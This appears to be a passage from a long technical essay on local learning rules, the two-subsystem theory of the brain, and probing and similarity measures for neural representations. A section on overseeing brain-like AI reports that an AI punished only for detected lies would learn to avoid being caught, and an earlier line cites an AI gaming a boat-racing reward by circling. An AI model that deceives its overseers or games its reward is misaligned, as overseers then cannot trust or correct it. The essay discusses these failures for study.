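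Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*. They trained networks of various sizes, some with more than a million weights, to classify pictures of clothing. They updated the weights after every trial, without averaging. The number of trials needed for an accurate gradient grew with the network, as theory predicts. But the number needed to reach 80 percent accuracy varied less than tenfold while the network grew more than a thousandfold. One network eventually reached 91.6 percent accuracy whether the noise was added at the neurons or at the weights, the same as with backpropagation.

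Training doesn't require an accurate gradient at every step, but without one it takes many small steps. That might be acceptable on the right hardware. Oripov and colleagues calculate that a chip running a million trials per second would complete a billion in 16 minutes.

Their result is weaker evidence about what a shared signal can teach the early layers. They point out that training the inner layers becomes unnecessary when layers are wide enough, because a trained readout from random features is already accurate. A large network could therefore reach 80 percent even if the reward barely changed its inner representations. The number of classes also strongly affected training time.

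The limits are clearer on harder tasks such as Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. Dalm and colleagues found that a six-layer network learned almost nothing on it with one noise sample per update. With 100 samples, their best method closely followed backpropagation's progress. That method perturbs one layer at a time, which makes the estimates more accurate but requires a separate run for each layer.

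Removing correlations between each layer's inputs also improved the estimates. If two inputs always rise together, you can't tell from a change in the loss which of them mattered. On a task of predicting the forces at a robot arm's joints, decorrelation lowered one variant's test loss from 15.86 to 9.79, close to the 9.48 of ordinary backpropagation. But decorrelation also lowered backpropagation's loss, to 7.02.

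Another remedy is to give the network more signals. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) divides a network into many small groups with their own losses, so that less noise from elsewhere obscures the effect of each neuron's own noise. One of its larger networks had a quarter of a million local losses. This makes learning from noise more practical, but it also brings the coordination problems of local objectives.

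Recent evidence suggests that the brain also uses more than a shared signal. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex controlled the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. As in the cursor experiment that Portes and colleagues proposed, the researchers knew which way each neuron's activity should change.

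The researchers found opposite signals in the two groups' dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive input. A shared error signal would have affected both groups in the same way. In all six mice, dendritic activity was relatively strong in the first group and weak in the second when the error was falling, and the pattern reversed when the error was rising. Activating inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites eliminated the opposing signals and disrupted learning. Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from broadcast chemicals such as dopamine works but is inefficient.

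The signals were so faint that a classifier using dendritic activity from before the end of a trial could distinguish successes from failures only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also followed the direction in which the error was changing, not its size, unlike standard backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals serve to change synapses and how much they are part of the cortex's ordinary moment-to-moment processing. Activating the inhibitory cells could have disrupted either.

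Theorists have proposed circuits that could deliver such signals. In Rossbroich and Zenke's model, each excitatory neuron has an inhibitory partner, and feedback from higher layers acts on the partner. Feedback that quiets the partner makes the excitatory neuron more active and lowers the threshold above which its connections strengthen. Feedback that excites the partner does the reverse. The learning rule is Hebbian, but the feedback determines whether connections strengthen or weaken. The model performed comparably to backpropagation on several tests, though Rossbroich and Zenke calculated the feedback connections from the network's forward weights and made no claim about how a brain would acquire them. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related theory in which feedback controls bursts of activity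 and inhibitory cells limit how many independent error signals get through.

Such feedback could also interfere with the sensory activity it is meant to correct. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists proposed solutions, including carrying feedback and sensory signals in separate neurons, carrying them in separate parts of one neuron, and keeping feedback too weak to disturb sensory activity.

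### Nudging the output towards a target

Weak feedback is the basis of *equilibrium propagation*, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017. It applies to networks that settle. Such a network has an *energy*, a function of its weights and activities, and once the input is fixed the activities change until they reach a minimum of the energy. Training on one example has three steps:

1. *Free phase.* Fix the input and let the network settle. The resulting output is the network's answer.
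2. *Nudged phase.* Add β times the loss to the energy, where β is a small number, and let the network settle again. The output moves slightly towards the target, and the disturbance spreads to the other neurons.
3. *Update.* Change each weight according to the difference between the two settled states, divided by β.

In many of these networks, the update is η/β times the difference between the product of the connected neurons' activities in the nudged phase and the same product in the free phase. The rule is Hebbian in the nudged phase and anti-Hebbian in the free phase. Unlike in the forward-forward algorithm, the designer doesn't have to invent false examples, because the network's own free-phase answer serves as the contrast.

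*Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works. When the network has settled freely, the internal forces on its activities balance, so at the start of the nudged phase the only unbalanced force comes from the loss. If the network moves only a little before it settles again, each part's shift carries the same information as the gradient.

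In *predictive coding*, for example, each layer's activity predicts the next layer's, and the energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. For the two-weight network, these errors are h − w₁x and y − w₂h. An ordinary forward pass gives h = 0.5 and y = 1. Both errors are then zero, so this is the free state.

Nudging the output with β = 0.01 moves it above its prediction, which creates an error there. The hidden activity then rises, which reduces the output error but creates an error at the hidden neuron. The network settles at h = 0.519 and y = 1.048, with errors of 0.019 at the hidden neuron and 0.0095 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its receiving neuron times the incoming activity, divided by β. This gives 1.90 for w₁ and 0.49 for w₂, compared with 2 and 0.5 from backpropagation.

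| How the designer applies the target | Push on w₁ | Push on w₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Nudge towards the target | 1.90 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| Average of a nudge towards it and one away | 2.01 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Output held at the target | 0.40 | 0.18 | 2.2 |

The last row shows *clamping*, the usual way to train predictive coding networks. It moves the hidden activity from 0.5 to 0.9, too far for the match with backpropagation to hold. A very weak clamp, which moves the output only slightly, restores the right ratio in this example. But with several outputs, even a very weak clamp generally doesn't follow the gradient of any loss, as Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) point out in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*.

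Millidge and colleagues identify three conditions under which settling networks recover the backpropagation gradient:

- The nudge is extremely small. This is the condition that equilibrium propagation uses.
- Feedback from later layers is much weaker than the signals coming up from earlier ones. Predictive coding can then approximate the gradient even with a clamped output.
- The weights change at the very first step of the nudged phase, before the network has moved away from its free state. The match can then be exact, but the network needs extra control signals to time the updates.

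Under these conditions, the network still has a global loss, which enters the energy at the output. As the network settles, the loss comes to influence every connection, although each connection's update is local. A designer can therefore steer the network by choosing a loss, as with backpropagation. Nudging allows any smooth loss, whereas clamping only allows a choice of target.

The choice between clamping and nudging matters in large networks. Kerjan and colleagues found that clamping did about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100, but much worse on a version of ImageNet with small images. Using nudges in both directions, they trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet. The correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23 percent of test images, compared with 12.2 percent for backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad report that equilibrium propagation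 had earlier reached 11.7 percent error on CIFAR-10 and come close to backpropagation on a reduced ImageNet.

These were simulations on ordinary processors. Equilibrium propagation is promising because a physical system could do the settling by itself, and *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025) explores this for coupled oscillators. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could run the nudged phase of their own network efficiently. Tiny nudges are also hard to measure in a noisy device or brain. Rossbroich and Zenke note that real feedback connections affect neural activity substantially.

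In *The least-control principle for local learning at equilibrium*, Meulemans, Zucchet and colleagues (2023) use a controller to drive the network to a state with the right output, pushing as hard as necessary instead of giving a tiny nudge. The weights then change so that the next push can be smaller. These updates are local and follow the gradient of the amount of control. The researchers give conditions under which reducing control also improves the network's performance without the controller. They report matching backpropagation on a series of benchmarks.

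Feedback alignment needs no settling because it sends the output error back through fixed random weights, whereas SOLO's blocks use a copy of the real readout. Each hidden neuron gets its own signal, but the signal becomes useful only as the forward weights adapt to it. They adapted much less well on ImageNet than in the two-weight network.

### Steering behaviour and steering representation

All of these signals can change what a network does, but they don't all change what it represents. For example, the earlier pair of neurons each respond to a mixture of brightness and shape. If a reward favours responses to shape, a readout can learn the combination of the neurons' outputs that gives shape exactly. If the reward later favours brightness, the readout can switch to the combination that gives brightness without any change to the hidden layer.

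This works only because the hidden layer contains both features. If both hidden neurons respond only to brightness, as two neurons trained with Oja's rule would, no reward applied to the readout can make the network respond to shape. The reward signal has to reach the hidden neurons' own connections.

Bredenberg and colleagues show that a shared reward can shape what a small network represents. The network's noisy neurons received the orientation of a stimulus, and some orientations were more common than others. When the reward depended on reproducing the orientation, most neurons came to respond best to the common orientations. When it depended on sorting orientations into two classes, with the boundary at the most common one, the neurons came to respond best to orientations on either side of the boundary. Each neuron's response then changed most steeply at the boundary, where a small difference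 in orientation could change the correct class. The inputs and the learning rule were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the reward.

| Signal | Steers behaviour | Steers representation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to the readout only | Yes, using features already present | No |
| Reward to every neuron | Yes | Yes in small networks, slowly and less certainly in large ones |
| Error through random feedback | Yes | Yes, but poorly on hard tasks |
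| Small nudge from a loss | Yes | Yes, about as well as backpropagation |

Even a perfect gradient shapes a representation only as far as the loss depends on it, so a network can satisfy the loss by using an accidental feature, such as a smudge that appears on every image of a 7. Nudging the output gives a designer the same control as a global loss, with the same weakness.

### Innate signals in the brain

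Animals have no designer to supply a reward or a target, so their brains must generate their own training signals. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), a post in a series on the safety of brain-like AI, explains this by dividing the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits. It controls reflexes and hormones, and sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

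The genome can build a circuit that detects an expanding dark patch overhead and makes a mouse run from a bird. It can't connect an innate reaction to a learned concept such as debt in the same way, because it can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent that concept. Byrnes argues that this is why the brain has two visual systems. The visual cortex learns whatever patterns occur in its input, while the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, detects a fixed set of important ones.

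People nevertheless feel dread about debt, so innate reactions must somehow become attached to learned concepts. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many *Thought Assessors*, circuits that learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. They would work roughly like this:

1. An innate circuit detects something important, such as pain, and emits a signal.
2. An assessor receives activity from many cortical neurons and uses it to predict that signal.
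3. Connections from neurons that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
4. Later, thinking about the concept is enough to activate the assessor, and the Steering Subsystem can react to that.

Suppose one cortical neuron is active in a dentist's waiting room, and the pain afterwards produces an innate signal of 1. If each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the signal, the prediction is 0.1 after one visit, 0.19 after two and 0.88 after 20. The waiting room alone now produces most of the reaction. This process needs no label for "dentist", because the timing of the innate signal identifies the relevant neurons.

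A Thought Assessor is thus a readout trained on innate reactions instead of labels. It steers behaviour by attaching value to concepts the cortex has already learned. It shares the usual weakness of readouts: it will use anything that predicts the signal, whether or not that is why the signal evolved.

Innate signals might also shape the concepts themselves. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone connects Byrnes's theory with the earlier proposal that evolution built many specialised cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex. He says Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of assessors, each predicting a different innate signal, such as crying, fleeing or getting goosebumps. Laughter, for example, may begin as an innate response to mild danger in a safe setting, as when someone tickles a baby. An assessor that learns to predict laughter could gradually extend it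 to jokes and awkward conversations.

Marblestone also describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an innate signal creates a new concept. A simple detector responds when one object makes another move, and the model learns to recognise the first object, which is usually a hand. Once it can identify hands, it can learn where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. The innate signal steers what the model represents by selecting which parts of the input it learns from.

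### The evidence for two subsystems

Catalogues of cell types in the mouse brain provide some support for the theory. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reports that the greatest variety of cell types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. Regions of the Learning Subsystem mostly repeat the same few types. We would expect this if evolution expanded a general learning machine by copying it and built innate reactions one at a time. The cell counts are independent support for the theory, but the interpretation isn't, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems.

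The variety of cells alone doesn't show what they do. Swallowing, for example, requires elaborate innate circuits that need not train the cortex. Stimulating these regions gives more direct evidence. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch or nausea, and in people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair and shame. These experiments show that deep circuits can generate motives, but not how those motives become attached to learned concepts.

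Imprinting bears more directly on that question. A newly hatched duckling learns to follow a particular individual, usually its mother, whose appearance its genome could not have specified. An innate tendency has evidently become attached to something learned. Marblestone mentions imprinting as a likely product of steering signals, but imprinting fits any theory in which an innate bias guides early learning, whether or not the theory includes Thought Assessors.

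A young songbird memorises an adult's song and then practises it. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised version, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which fits the idea of many separate training signals better than that of one broadcast reward.

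The two-subsystem theory divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch, not by age, and both parts are ancient. A reader might object that it resembles the "triune brain", the discredited idea that evolution added an emotional brain and then a rational one on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that the triune theory is wrong, and points out that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers.

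That division isn't strict either, since the steering regions also change with experience. Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and social rank can alter the strength of innate drives. They compare this to updating a few variables in a program, unlike the large-scale learning in the cortex. The comparison is plausible, but nobody has measured where one kind of change ends and the other begins. The songbird's reward also shows that learned content feeds back into the signals that are supposed to steer learning.

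The details of Thought Assessors are the most speculative part. Byrnes places them mainly in and around the striatum, but Marblestone concedes that the proposal is far from validated and that neither its anatomy nor its algorithms are fully worked out. Testing it properly might require large new brain-mapping projects.

Innate steering also fails when the world changes, because a fixed signal keeps rewarding what it detects even when that no longer serves its original purpose. Caribou begin their migration according to the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. The warming climate has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Similarly, people's taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce. Chen and Macosko compare such cases to an AI system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles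 instead of finishing the race.

### Whether people could act as the steering subsystem

If AI developers built a brain-like system, they might try to do the Steering Subsystem's job themselves by rewarding the AI for good thoughts. Byrnes doubts this could work, partly because of speed. A system thinking as fast as a person might have ten thoughts per second, and Byrnes expects brain-like systems to run 10 to 100 times faster than that, in millions of copies.

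The other reason is that people would not understand the thoughts, which would be patterns of activity in an enormous learned model, including concepts the AI had invented. Byrnes compares the task to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is doing in a game from a list of the connections in his brain.

A reader replied that Carlsen's Steering Subsystem doesn't understand chess either. It responds to signals such as the expected pleasure of winning, and Thought Assessors connect those signals to his ideas about the game. People could likewise train an AI's assessors to predict outcomes that people understand, without interpreting the AI's thoughts. The reader admitted that listing all such outcomes might be too hard. Byrnes accepted the point and revised the passage to discuss a scorecard of assessors for qualities such as honesty. People wouldn't need to grade the scorecard by hand,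 since they already know that honesty is good and could automate that part.

The reply shows that steering a system doesn't require fully understanding it. But an assessor still has to learn from a reliable signal. The innate circuit for pain responds to events in the body, which a person can't easily fake by thinking. People have no comparable detector for dishonesty in an AI. As Byrnes points out, they can punish the AI only for the lies they catch, and an assessor trained on those punishments would learn to predict getting caught.

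## Testing what information a representation contains

Designers who can't rely on a training signal to teach what they meant need to examine what the network learned. If the network has a global loss, they can at least start from that. A network whose layers learned from local rules may have no output of its own, only layers of activity, so they have to examine the activity. They usually use a *probe*, a readout that researchers train afterwards to test whether they can recover some piece of information from a representation.

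To probe a layer for shape, researchers freeze the network's weights, run labelled pictures through it and record the layer's activity for each one. They fit a readout to some of these records and count how often it gives the right answer on the rest. Two kinds of probe are common:

- A *linear probe* learns one weight per neuron for each class. The score for class c is w_c · h + b_c, where h is the layer's activity, w_c holds the weights and b_c is a constant. The class with the highest score is the answer.
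- A *nearest-neighbour probe* has no weights to learn. It stores the activity for every labelled picture, finds the stored pattern closest to the new picture's, and copies that picture's label.

An accuracy of 80 percent means that this kind of readout, given this many labels, recovers the class of 80 percent of new pictures. A more flexible readout might recover more, so the information may be present even if the score is poor. Even a good score doesn't prove that the network itself uses the information, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* draws (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

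### What to compare the accuracy with

A probe's accuracy means little on its own, because some of it would be there without any learning in the network. Here are some invented figures for a task with ten equally common classes:

| What the linear probe receives (invented numbers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activity of the trained network | 80% |
| Activity of an untrained network of the same shape | 70% |
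| Raw pixels | 60% |
| Activity of the trained network, with shuffled labels | 10% |

Training the network accounts for 10 of the 80 points. Another 10 come from its architecture, since even random weights turn the pixels into a larger and more varied set of features. The probe would score the remaining 60 on the pixels alone, including 10 from guessing. The 10 points from training are a net figure, so training may have destroyed information about some classes while adding more about others.

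The untrained control can change the conclusion. For example, a single SoftHebb layer beat guessing by 61 points, but random weights alone accounted for about 54 of them.

Pretraining can also bring only small gains in large networks. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested seven networks pretrained on large collections of measurements over time, such as sensor readings. They compared each network with five randomly initialised copies on up to 27 classification datasets, using four kinds of readout. Average accuracy was 68.9 percent with pretraining and 66.4 percent without. Pretraining helped in 127 of 183 comparisons and hurt in 53. After correction for multiple tests, only one pretrained network had a statistically significant advantage over its random copies, but with so few datasets per network, the tests could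 easily miss a small advantage.

Shuffled labels, by contrast, check the probe itself. If the probe still beats chance on new pictures after the labels are shuffled, there is a leak somewhere in the procedure. For language, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more demanding version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. These labels have nothing to do with grammar or meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy but also gets 90 percent on the random labels (again, invented numbers), it may be relying more on memorised words than on grammatical structure in the representation. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 5 percentage points, the probe's *selectivity*.

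### How much of the score belongs to the readout

Unlike an end-to-end classifier, a stack of Hebbian layers has no accuracy until someone attaches a readout and trains it on labels. The resulting score depends on both the layers and the readout. This complicates comparisons between networks because different readouts can rank them in different orders.

It is easy to construct two networks for which this fails. In network A, the first neuron's activity is ten times the picture's brightness, and the second's is +1 for round objects and −1 for square ones. A linear probe can identify shape perfectly by giving the first neuron zero weight, but a nearest-neighbour probe measures distance using both neurons. Suppose the new picture is round with a brightness of 0.5, so its activity is (5, 1). A stored round picture with a brightness of 0.9 has activity (9, 1), at a distance of 4. A stored square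 picture with a brightness of 0.6 has activity (6, −1), at a distance of about 2.2, so the probe wrongly classifies the new picture as square.

In network B, each of the two neurons is either +1 or −1, and the object is round when they agree and square when they differ. A nearest-neighbour probe identifies the shape correctly every time. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the two activities, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A researcher with a linear probe would therefore choose network A, and one with a nearest-neighbour probe would choose network B, though both networks contain all the information about shape.

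*Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) reports the same disagreement in an action-recognition test. On UCF-101, a set of short videos of 101 human activities, one of two established image networks scored 88.1 percent with nearest neighbours and 46.4 percent with a linear readout. The other scored 92.1 and 33.7 percent. Part of the large gap between the two readouts may arise because UCF-101 contains several clips cut from the same source video. If such clips are split between the training and test sets, a nearest-neighbour probe can do well by finding another clip of the same scene.

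The apparent benefit of training also depends on the readout. For MOMENT-Large, one of the networks that Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested, pretraining added 2.6 points with linear readouts and 0.9 with nonlinear ones. For Mantis, another of the networks, it added 1.2 points with linear readouts and 4.0 with nonlinear ones. Subtracting the untrained score therefore doesn't remove the readout's influence.

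If a later system will use the representation, it is sensible to choose the probe that most resembles that system. For example, a linear probe is a fair test of a layer that will feed a linear output. When nobody knows how the representation will be used, as in most research on local rules, it is safest to report several readouts, each with its own untrained control, and to distrust a ranking that only one of them supports. Mansur and Zylberberg's finding that very wide layers can do without end-to-end training, for instance, relies on a nearest-neighbour readout.

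### Comparing two representations without labels

Another approach compares the network with a reference, such as a second network or a brain, and needs no class labels. Neurons in one system have no counterparts in the other, so the comparison has to use how the pictures relate to one another within each system.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) does this in two steps. For each pair of pictures i and j, it calculates a dissimilarity, often

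D_ij = 1 − r(x_i, x_j),

where x_i is the pattern of activity for picture i and r is the correlation between the two patterns across neurons. It then lists the dissimilarities for each system and computes the rank correlation of the two lists. If three pairs have dissimilarities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 in a network and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 in a brain, the order is the same in both and the RSA score is 1.

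*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a close relative that researchers use mostly between networks. It first subtracts each neuron's average over all the pictures. The similarity of two pictures is then the inner product of their patterns, K_ij = x_i · x_j in one network and L_ij = y_i · y_j in the other, and the score is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

with each sum taken over all pairs. It runs from 0 to 1.

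Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change CKA, or RSA with ordinary distances, so neither measure can show whether brightness and shape have their own directions. Both also give the most weight to whatever varies most. The table compares four networks with one that has a neuron for brightness (variance 4) and a neuron for shape (variance 1).

| Second network | Can a linear probe find shape? | CKA |
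|---|---|---|
| Same features, rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | 1.00 |
| Brightness only | No | 0.97 |
| Same features, with shape multiplied by 3 | Yes | 0.62 |
| Shape only | Yes | 0.24 |

A network that has lost all information about shape scores 0.97, while one that has kept all its information and only represents shape more strongly scores 0.62. A designer who wanted a network that represents shape and used the first network as a reference would pick the wrong candidate.

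CKA is also unreliable when there are more neurons than pictures. If two networks each have p neurons whose activities are independent random noise, their expected score with n pictures is roughly p/(p + n). With 1,000 neurons, that is 0.91 for 100 pictures and 0.09 for 10,000. Corrected versions of the formula remove this bias but don't help with outliers. Because the formula multiplies similarities together, one picture that produces enormous activity in both networks can push the score towards 1, regardless of how the networks respond to the other pictures.

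RSA can also mislead, because its correlations are affected by any response that all the pictures share. Suppose two pictures change three neurons in opposite ways, by (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Their correlation is −1 and their dissimilarity is 2, the largest possible. If every picture also produces a common response of (10, 0, −10), the patterns become (11, −1, −10) and (9, 1, −10), and the dissimilarity drops to 0.015, even though the difference between the two patterns is the same as before. Whether researchers subtract the common response before computing correlations can therefore decide the result, as it did in a recent series of studies on learning rules and the brain.

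### Four learning rules and the visual cortex

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) tests whether the learning rule affects how closely a network resembles the human visual system. Leutenegger trained a small convolutional network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, five times with each of four learning rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). In the predictive coding and STDP versions, backpropagation still trained the top two layers. A fifth version was left untrained.

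The brain data came from functional MRI scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects. These scans track blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. The table shows RSA scores for V1, the first area of the cortex to process images, and for LOC and IT, two later areas that respond to objects. The last row gives the average agreement between one person's scans and those of the other two.

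| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | V1 | LOC | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| *Agreement between people* | | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

At V1, the untrained network resembled human brain responses more closely than any trained network did, and as closely as people's responses resemble one another. At LOC, networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP did better than the untrained network, but the trained networks did not differ reliably from one another. At IT, the networks could not be distinguished. These results suggested that a convolutional architecture already resembles early vision and that training by any rule reduces the resemblance.

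A follow-up overturned that conclusion within the year. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the gap depended on picture size. The networks had trained on pictures 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used pictures 224 pixels wide. At 224 pixels the untrained network led backpropagation by 0.030, and at 32 pixels the two were equal. The follow-up also replaced the network with a single number for each picture, its average brightness. That number scored 0.054 at V1, as high as the untrained network, so a score at that level need not be evidence of brain-like vision.

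In November, Leutenegger (2026) reported in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* that most of the untrained network's remaining lead came from a response common to all 720 pictures, which the original analysis had not removed. Subtracting it cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that leaving such a response in would create the same false lead in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a second collection of scans, from eight people. This happened in all eight, with a lead of 0.116. With that dataset's standard processing, the untrained network trailed the trained one by 0.012.

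The November study also replaced RSA with a fitted linear readout that predicts the response of each *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue, from the network's activity. A constant response does not affect this method, because the readout already fits a constant for each voxel. With this method, backpropagation did better than the untrained network in both datasets, and better than the other three learning rules in the original one. The best predictor, however, was a simple map of brightness and contrast. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with the pictures divided into a four-by-four grid, the map's average correlation with V1 was 0.417, compared with 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network. It is still unclear whether the networks capture anything about V1 that the map misses. Leutenegger tried to measure this in the original dataset, but the method failed a sanity check.

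In the original dataset, shuffling the features gave a score of about −0.075 rather than zero because of how the method pooled its predictions, so a network that scored zero was doing better than chance. The way the untrained network is prepared can also affect its score. In one person's data, two untrained networks differed only in the settings of their normalisation layers, which rescale activity. Their RSA scores were 0.047 apart, but their scores with the fitted readout were nearly the same.

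Of 28 distinct ways of running the RSA on the original scans, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured backpropagation, and 14 favoured neither. The untrained network still leads by 0.023 in that dataset when ordinary distances replace correlations, and nobody has explained why. Leutenegger has since added a note to the April paper that its main result is not robust. Backpropagation's advantage over no training held up at LOC, a later, object-related area, so the best-supported finding is that training matters there. The training rule for that area remains unresolved.

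### Predictive networks that match the brain

In October 2026, Gütlin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about local learning, using larger networks and a different objective. Their Predictive Brain Networks have five levels, each with an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that uses the result to predict what comes next. The networks learned from short, unlabelled videos of everyday scenes. In the main version, each level has its own contrastive objective, like the blocks in Greedy InfoMax, and backpropagation operates within levels but not between them.

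The researchers built five other versions of the network. One was untrained, one used backpropagation with its contrastive objective only at the top, and one had an objective at every level but let gradients pass between levels. The last two kept the levels isolated and followed older theories of predictive coding more strictly by passing upwards only the part of the input that the prediction missed.

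The study compared all six versions with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, two standard networks trained on labelled photographs, and with PredNet, an earlier predictive network. It used brain activity as the reference, measured in seven visual regions as people viewed 515 pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Each version therefore has 14 comparisons with the standard networks, one for each network in each region.

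| Version | Significantly closer to the brain than a standard network | Significantly further away |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated levels (main version) | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Two versions with gradients between levels | 16 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Two versions that pass on only prediction errors | 2 of 28 | 21 of 28 |

Blocking gradients between the levels seems to have done little harm, since versions with the same architecture that let gradients through did about equally well. The locally trained networks also beat the standard ones, but this is weak evidence for local learning because the standard networks differ in training data, architecture and objective. Sending only errors upwards did much more harm than blocking gradients, probably because anything a lower level predicts correctly then doesn't reach the levels above.

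The untrained version did no better than PredNet in any region, while every trained version beat PredNet in all seven, so architecture alone doesn't explain the result. For the main scores, the researchers used brain responses to other pictures to weight each network's features before comparing them, but an analysis without this fitting gave similar results. The standard networks did best at recognising actions in video, although they were not the closest to the brain.

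### What a match says about designers' wishes

A high score on any of these measures shows that two systems group a particular set of pictures in similar ways. It is evidence that a network has learned the information its designers wanted only to the extent that the reference system represents that information. V1, for example, responds strongly to contrast, so a network that matched it perfectly would be a good model of early vision but could still be useless to a designer who cares about shape.

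Even with a suitable reference, a similarity score doesn't show which part of the reference the network matches. Human object areas respond to shape but also to many other properties, and the CKA example shows that a high score can come entirely from a part that isn't being tested. In the November study, the networks' RSA scores reached only 10 to 15 percent of the agreement between people, so the match could easily leave out shape.

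Designers can make the test more specific by building the reference themselves. To test for shape, they could assign a dissimilarity of 0 to every pair of pictures with the same shape and 1 to every other pair, then use pictures in which brightness varies independently of shape. A match with this reference would be evidence that the representation contains information about shape. But someone would have to label every picture, which removes the test's main advantage over a probe.

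*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys comparisons of representations in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It distinguishes measuring the similarity of two systems' representations from increasing it. A designer could increase it by training a network to match human judgements of similarity, which is a form of steering. A high score on the same judgements would then no longer be independent evidence that the representations are similar. The survey lists as an open problem whether making representations more alike also makes behaviour more alike.

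### Measures that need neither labels nor a reference

When engineers have neither labels nor a reference, or want a number they can follow in every layer during training, they most often use *effective rank*, which estimates how many directions a representation uses. Garrido and colleagues proposed it in *RankMe* (2023) for choosing between self-supervised networks without labels, because networks with a higher effective rank tended to give better readouts.

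To compute it, put the activity patterns for many pictures in a table, with one row per picture, and find the table's *singular values* σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure the strength of each independent direction. Divide each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

If every picture produces the same activity, there is only one direction and the effective rank is 1. If 100 directions are equally strong, it is 100. (Wu and colleagues measured the diversity of error signals with the same idea but a different formula, so the numbers aren't interchangeable.)

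This makes effective rank a good way to detect collapse, including when the representations of different pictures become nearly identical in deeper layers. It would also detect the redundancy in a layer of ten neurons that have all learned brightness, because that layer has an effective rank of 1 however well each neuron follows its own learning rule.

But the formula doesn't account for what the directions contain. For the neurons with brightness of variance 4 and shape of variance 1, the singular values are in the ratio 2 to 1 and the effective rank is 1.89. Replacing shape with random camera noise of variance 4 raises the effective rank to 2. Replacing brightness instead with a second copy of shape lowers it to 1, even though the layer then represents only what the designer wanted. An engineer choosing among these three layers by effective rank would pick the one with the noise. The language-model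 block that encoded position and document fingerprints instead of useful content might well have passed this test too, since telling positions and documents apart required many distinct patterns.

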